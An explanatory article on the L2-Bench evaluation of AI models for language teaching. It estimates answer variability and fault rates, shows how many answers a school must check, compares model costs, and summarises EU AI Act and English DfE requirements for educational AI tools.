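A teacher could learn model A's weaknesses and correct for them every time. Model B might give her an excellent reading exercise on Monday and a poor one on Tuesday from the same request. Model C would usually look slightly better than model A, but one of its three bad answers could reach a class.

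A reply with a serious fault may lose few points. Under L2-Bench's rubric, a culturally offensive reply to a learner who panics when speaking could still score 75%.

### Asking for the same thing twice

Each model in L2-Bench answered every task three times, always from the same wording. Edgell and colleagues do not report how far the three answers differed, but their standard errors (SE) allow an estimate. If 8% to 15% of the variance behind each SE comes from differences between runs, as their figures imply, the standard deviation of repeated answers is:

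**σ = √(3 × share × 1,000 × SE²)**

This gives 5 to 7 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 11 to 15 for Magistral Small. If a teacher asked Claude for the same lesson plan twice, the two scores would typically differ by 6 to 8 points. Failing the timing criterion in the music lesson lowers the score by about 9 points, so one plan might fit into 45 minutes and the other might not. Teachers also word their requests differently from day to day, which probably adds to the variation.

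Small failure rates add up over several requests. Suppose a model writes a text at the right level 90% of the time, and each try is independent. A teacher who needs three texts for three groups will get all three at the right level only 73% of the time.

### How often did the models make serious mistakes?

All nine models broke some of L2-Bench's negative criteria. Edgell and colleagues show the rates in a heatmap, which covers answers unsuitable for the learners' culture, the teacher or the available resources. Its caption also lists data privacy among the criteria the models broke. Neither the paper's text nor Knight and Edgell's summary gives the rates as numbers, so readers cannot tell whether a fault occurred in one answer in 20 or one in 2,000. The underlying verdicts may be in *L2-bench results in EveryEvalEver format*.

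Every model had violations, but some of these may be the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly reported a cultural fault in 1% of answers, a faultless model that answered 1,000 tasks three times would appear to have about 30 violations. The judge's real rate of false alarms on negative criteria is unknown, but in the check against practitioners it marked as failed about 6% of the criteria that people had passed. The violation rates would be much more useful if a teacher read the flagged answers and removed the false alarms.

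Some rates also depend on very few tasks. Only 39 tasks have a low-resource setting, where ignoring a lack of equipment matters most. If a model made this mistake in two of them, its rate would be 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 17%. Running each task three times helps little, because the requests stay the same.

### What a clean check can prove

Suppose a school checks 100 of a model's lesson plans and finds no serious fault. If the model's true fault rate were 3%, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, the check therefore rules out rates above about 3%, but it cannot rule out 2% or 1%. For *n* answers without a fault, a good approximation is:

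**highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ *n***

The table applies this to a teacher who uses 180 plans a year, about one per school day. It also covers a class of 30 children who each send a chatbot ten messages a week for 36 weeks, which produces 10,800 replies in total.

| Answers checked, none faulty | Highest plausible fault rate | Faulty plans a year, out of 180 | Faulty replies a year, out of 10,800 |
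|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 17 | 1,030 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5 | 320 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 11 |

These are upper limits, and the true numbers could be much lower. Finding one fault in 100 answers raises the limit to about 4.7%.

The formula assumes that the checker notices every fault, which is optimistic because practitioners in the L2-Bench study often disagreed about failures. If a checker notices only half of the serious faults, finding none in 100 answers is about as informative as a perfect checker finding none in 50, and the limit doubles to 6%. The sample also has to resemble real use, because a hundred grammar explanations without a fault are poor evidence of how a chatbot will respond to an upset child.

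### A plan the teacher reads and a reply a child reads

If 3% of a model's lesson plans have a serious fault, the teacher in the table receives about five faulty plans a year. If she spots four of them while reading, only one reaches the class, and she can still abandon it during the lesson. If a chatbot has the same fault rate and nobody reviews its replies, about 320 faulty replies reach the children in a year, or nine a week.

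To bring that down to one faulty reply a year, the chatbot's fault rate would have to be about 1 in 10,800, more than 300 times lower. To show that the rate was that low, somebody would have to check around 32,000 replies without finding a fault. No school can do this, so it makes more sense to limit the damage a bad reply can do. The class could use the chatbot only while a teacher is in the room, as the students in Nigeria did, or the school could allow set tasks such as ordering food and block open conversation.

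The acceptable rate also depends on the kind of fault. A reply that is slightly too hard for an A2 learner is a nuisance, and most teachers would tolerate it 3% of the time. A wrong correction is worse because the learner may remember it. A reply that advises a bullied child to keep quiet is unacceptable even at the lowest rate a school could measure. A school should therefore decide which faults are serious, and set a limit for each kind, before anyone reads the model's answers.

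Teachers' reviews can also become less reliable. Knight and Edgell warn of "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's term for accepting AI output without enough critical thought. A teacher who has read fifty good plans will probably read the next one faster. If she then catches only half of the faults, two or three faulty plans a year reach the class instead of one.

Teachers also write bad plans, and L2-Bench has no answers from teachers working without AI, so a school that finds faults in 3% of a model's plans does not know whether its own staff do better. An adult practising alone in the evening may otherwise get no reply at all, and could reasonably accept more mistakes than a primary school should.

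### Testing a product locally

A school or developer can start with the L2-Bench tasks closest to its own classes, using the filters that Edgell and colleagues provide, but these quickly leave few tasks. There are 151 lower-secondary tasks, so if they were spread evenly over the six CEFR levels, about 25 would be at A2, and perhaps one of those would have a low-resource setting. With 25 tasks, even the best model's average is uncertain by more than 4 points either way, and finding no faults rules out only fault rates above 11%. It is better to filter by age and level alone, then add requests that the school's teachers have typed in the past month.

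The test should cover the product that the class will use. Edgell and colleagues tested bare models, but a company selling a teaching tool adds its own instructions, curriculum materials and filters. These additions can improve or worsen the results, as the longer instructions in SIT-Eval did. A product's performance may therefore differ considerably from its underlying model's leaderboard score.

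Developers can adapt Oxford University Press's *L2-Bench Pipeline* (2026), free software that collects a model's answers and has the judge mark them. At the published cost of about 0.3 cents per answer, marking 1,000 answers three times would cost about $9. The tasks have a share-alike licence, so a company that publishes an adapted version must release it on the same terms. A school without a programmer can paste 30 tasks into the product and run each one three times to see how much the answers change.

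The school's own teachers should then grade a sample, because the judge missed about one in five of the failures that practitioners found, and because the school may disagree with those practitioners about matters such as how many errors to correct. The main drawback is the time it takes. Edgell and colleagues allowed about 10 minutes for a person to mark one answer against its rubric, so 100 answers would take nearly 17 hours, or 33 if two teachers marked each one. Reading only for serious faults is faster, so a school could apply the full rubric to 30 answers and check a few hundred more that way. Mixing in some of the teachers' own plans, without labels, would show how the model compares with the staff.

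A school needs to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, which may happen without teachers noticing. If the school keeps its requests and the old answers, it can compare the two versions request by request. This comparison will reveal a large change in quality but not a rise in rare faults. A tester would need about 770 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the fault rate from 1% to 3%. Suppliers have to run tests of that size, and schools can ask them for the results.

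After launch, everyday use provides a much larger sample than any test. A teacher could read 20 randomly chosen chatbot conversations a week, and children could have a button to report strange replies. Children won't report every error, since learners rarely notice a wrong correction.

### Is the best model worth the money?

Knight and Edgell report that models differed roughly a hundredfold in cost, but the more expensive ones did not always produce proportionally better results. They give no prices in their text, but if the cheap model cost a tenth of a cent per answer, the best one would cost about 10 cents.

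| Use | Cheap model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher, 180 plans a year | $0.18 | $18 |
| One class, 10,800 chatbot replies a year | $11 | $1,080 |
| 1,000 such classes | $10,800 | $1,080,000 |

For lesson planning, the price difference between the models is small compared with the cost of a teacher's time. A teacher paid $30 an hour earns 10 cents in 12 seconds, so a model that costs 10 cents more per plan pays for itself if it saves 12 seconds of editing. The cheaper model may still be the right choice if its plans need no more editing than the expensive model's.

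For a company with many young users, the difference is more than a million dollars a year. Companies are therefore under the most pressure to choose a cheap model for products that children use directly, where nobody checks the replies and the model has to be most reliable. A developer could reduce this conflict between cost and reliability by using the cheap model for routine exercises and the expensive one for feedback and for any message that suggests a learner is upset. It would then have to test how well the product recognises such messages.

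### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent changes to the Act, stresses that only certain uses in education are high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists systems that decide on admission, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a person should receive, or watch for cheating in tests.

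| What the system does in a school | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Writes a lesson plan or worksheet for a teacher | No |
| Plays a waiter in conversation practice | No, unless it also evaluates the learner |
| Marks essays or assigns a CEFR level | Usually yes |
| Uses a learner's results to choose their next unit | Usually yes |

Systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do a narrow procedural task, are exempt unless they profile people.

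The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. The system must be appropriately accurate and consistent, and the provider must state its accuracy in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum score or maximum fault rate. Schools that use such a system to help make decisions about learners must tell those learners. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) lists this duty among those with a grace period.

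These rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for high-risk uses in education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm summary, attributes the delay partly to difficulties with technical standards. Systems already on the market by December 2027 are exempt until someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities, which probably include state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified.

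The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that a system loses its exemption if its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count. If it does, the developer of an essay-marking tool might keep an outdated model to avoid the new obligations.

The duties for planning tools are lighter. Schools and suppliers must help their staff understand AI, though Cuatrecasas notes that the Act does not require any particular level of understanding. Systems that generate text, images or audio must mark their output as AI-generated. Systems launched before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Learners must also be able to tell that a chatbot is an AI.

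### What England expects

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), last updated on 19 January 2026, sets out the product safety standards expected in England. The standards are non-binding guidance for suppliers, but they refer to laws that suppliers must follow, such as data protection law. The department's staff training materials, *Safe use of generative AI in education* (2025), advise schools always to follow the standards.

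Planning tools and learner-facing tools both have to meet the standards on security, privacy, intellectual property, testing, governance and manipulation. A supplier of a lesson planner should assess its risks, handle complaints, test new versions before release and get permission before training a model on teachers' work. The tool should not flatter the teacher or show unjustified confidence. None of these standards covers lesson quality. In *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards* (Urquhart), Oak National Academy, the maker of Aila, claims to exceed the standards, but even if well founded, that claim would be evidence of safety, not of good teaching.

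Learner-facing tools have to meet five further groups of standards, on filtering, monitoring, thinking skills, emotional development and mental health. Several of them affect language practice directly:

- **Answers.** A product should start with hints and show a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt. Correcting a draft that the learner wrote would probably meet this standard, but writing the email for them would not.
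- **Role-play.** Products should avoid "I think" and human-like characters, but the department makes an exception for role-play in language practice if it is short and clearly framed. A chatbot can therefore play the waiter.
- **Personal topics.** Conversation prompts should not draw out personal or emotional information. Beginners' courses usually include questions about family and daily life, so a developer may have to let learners answer as an invented person.
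- **Distress.** A product should recognise signs of distress and always direct the learner to human help. L2-Bench's shared criteria for emotional support give no points for this.

The department expects suppliers to do "sufficient" testing but does not define how much that is. It also expects them to support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence", so a school can reasonably ask how many answers the supplier checked, who checked them, how many serious faults they found and which version of the model they tested. The department is working with the University of Oxford on an online guide, and AIEOU's *Call for Submissions* invites examples of what the standards mean in practice.
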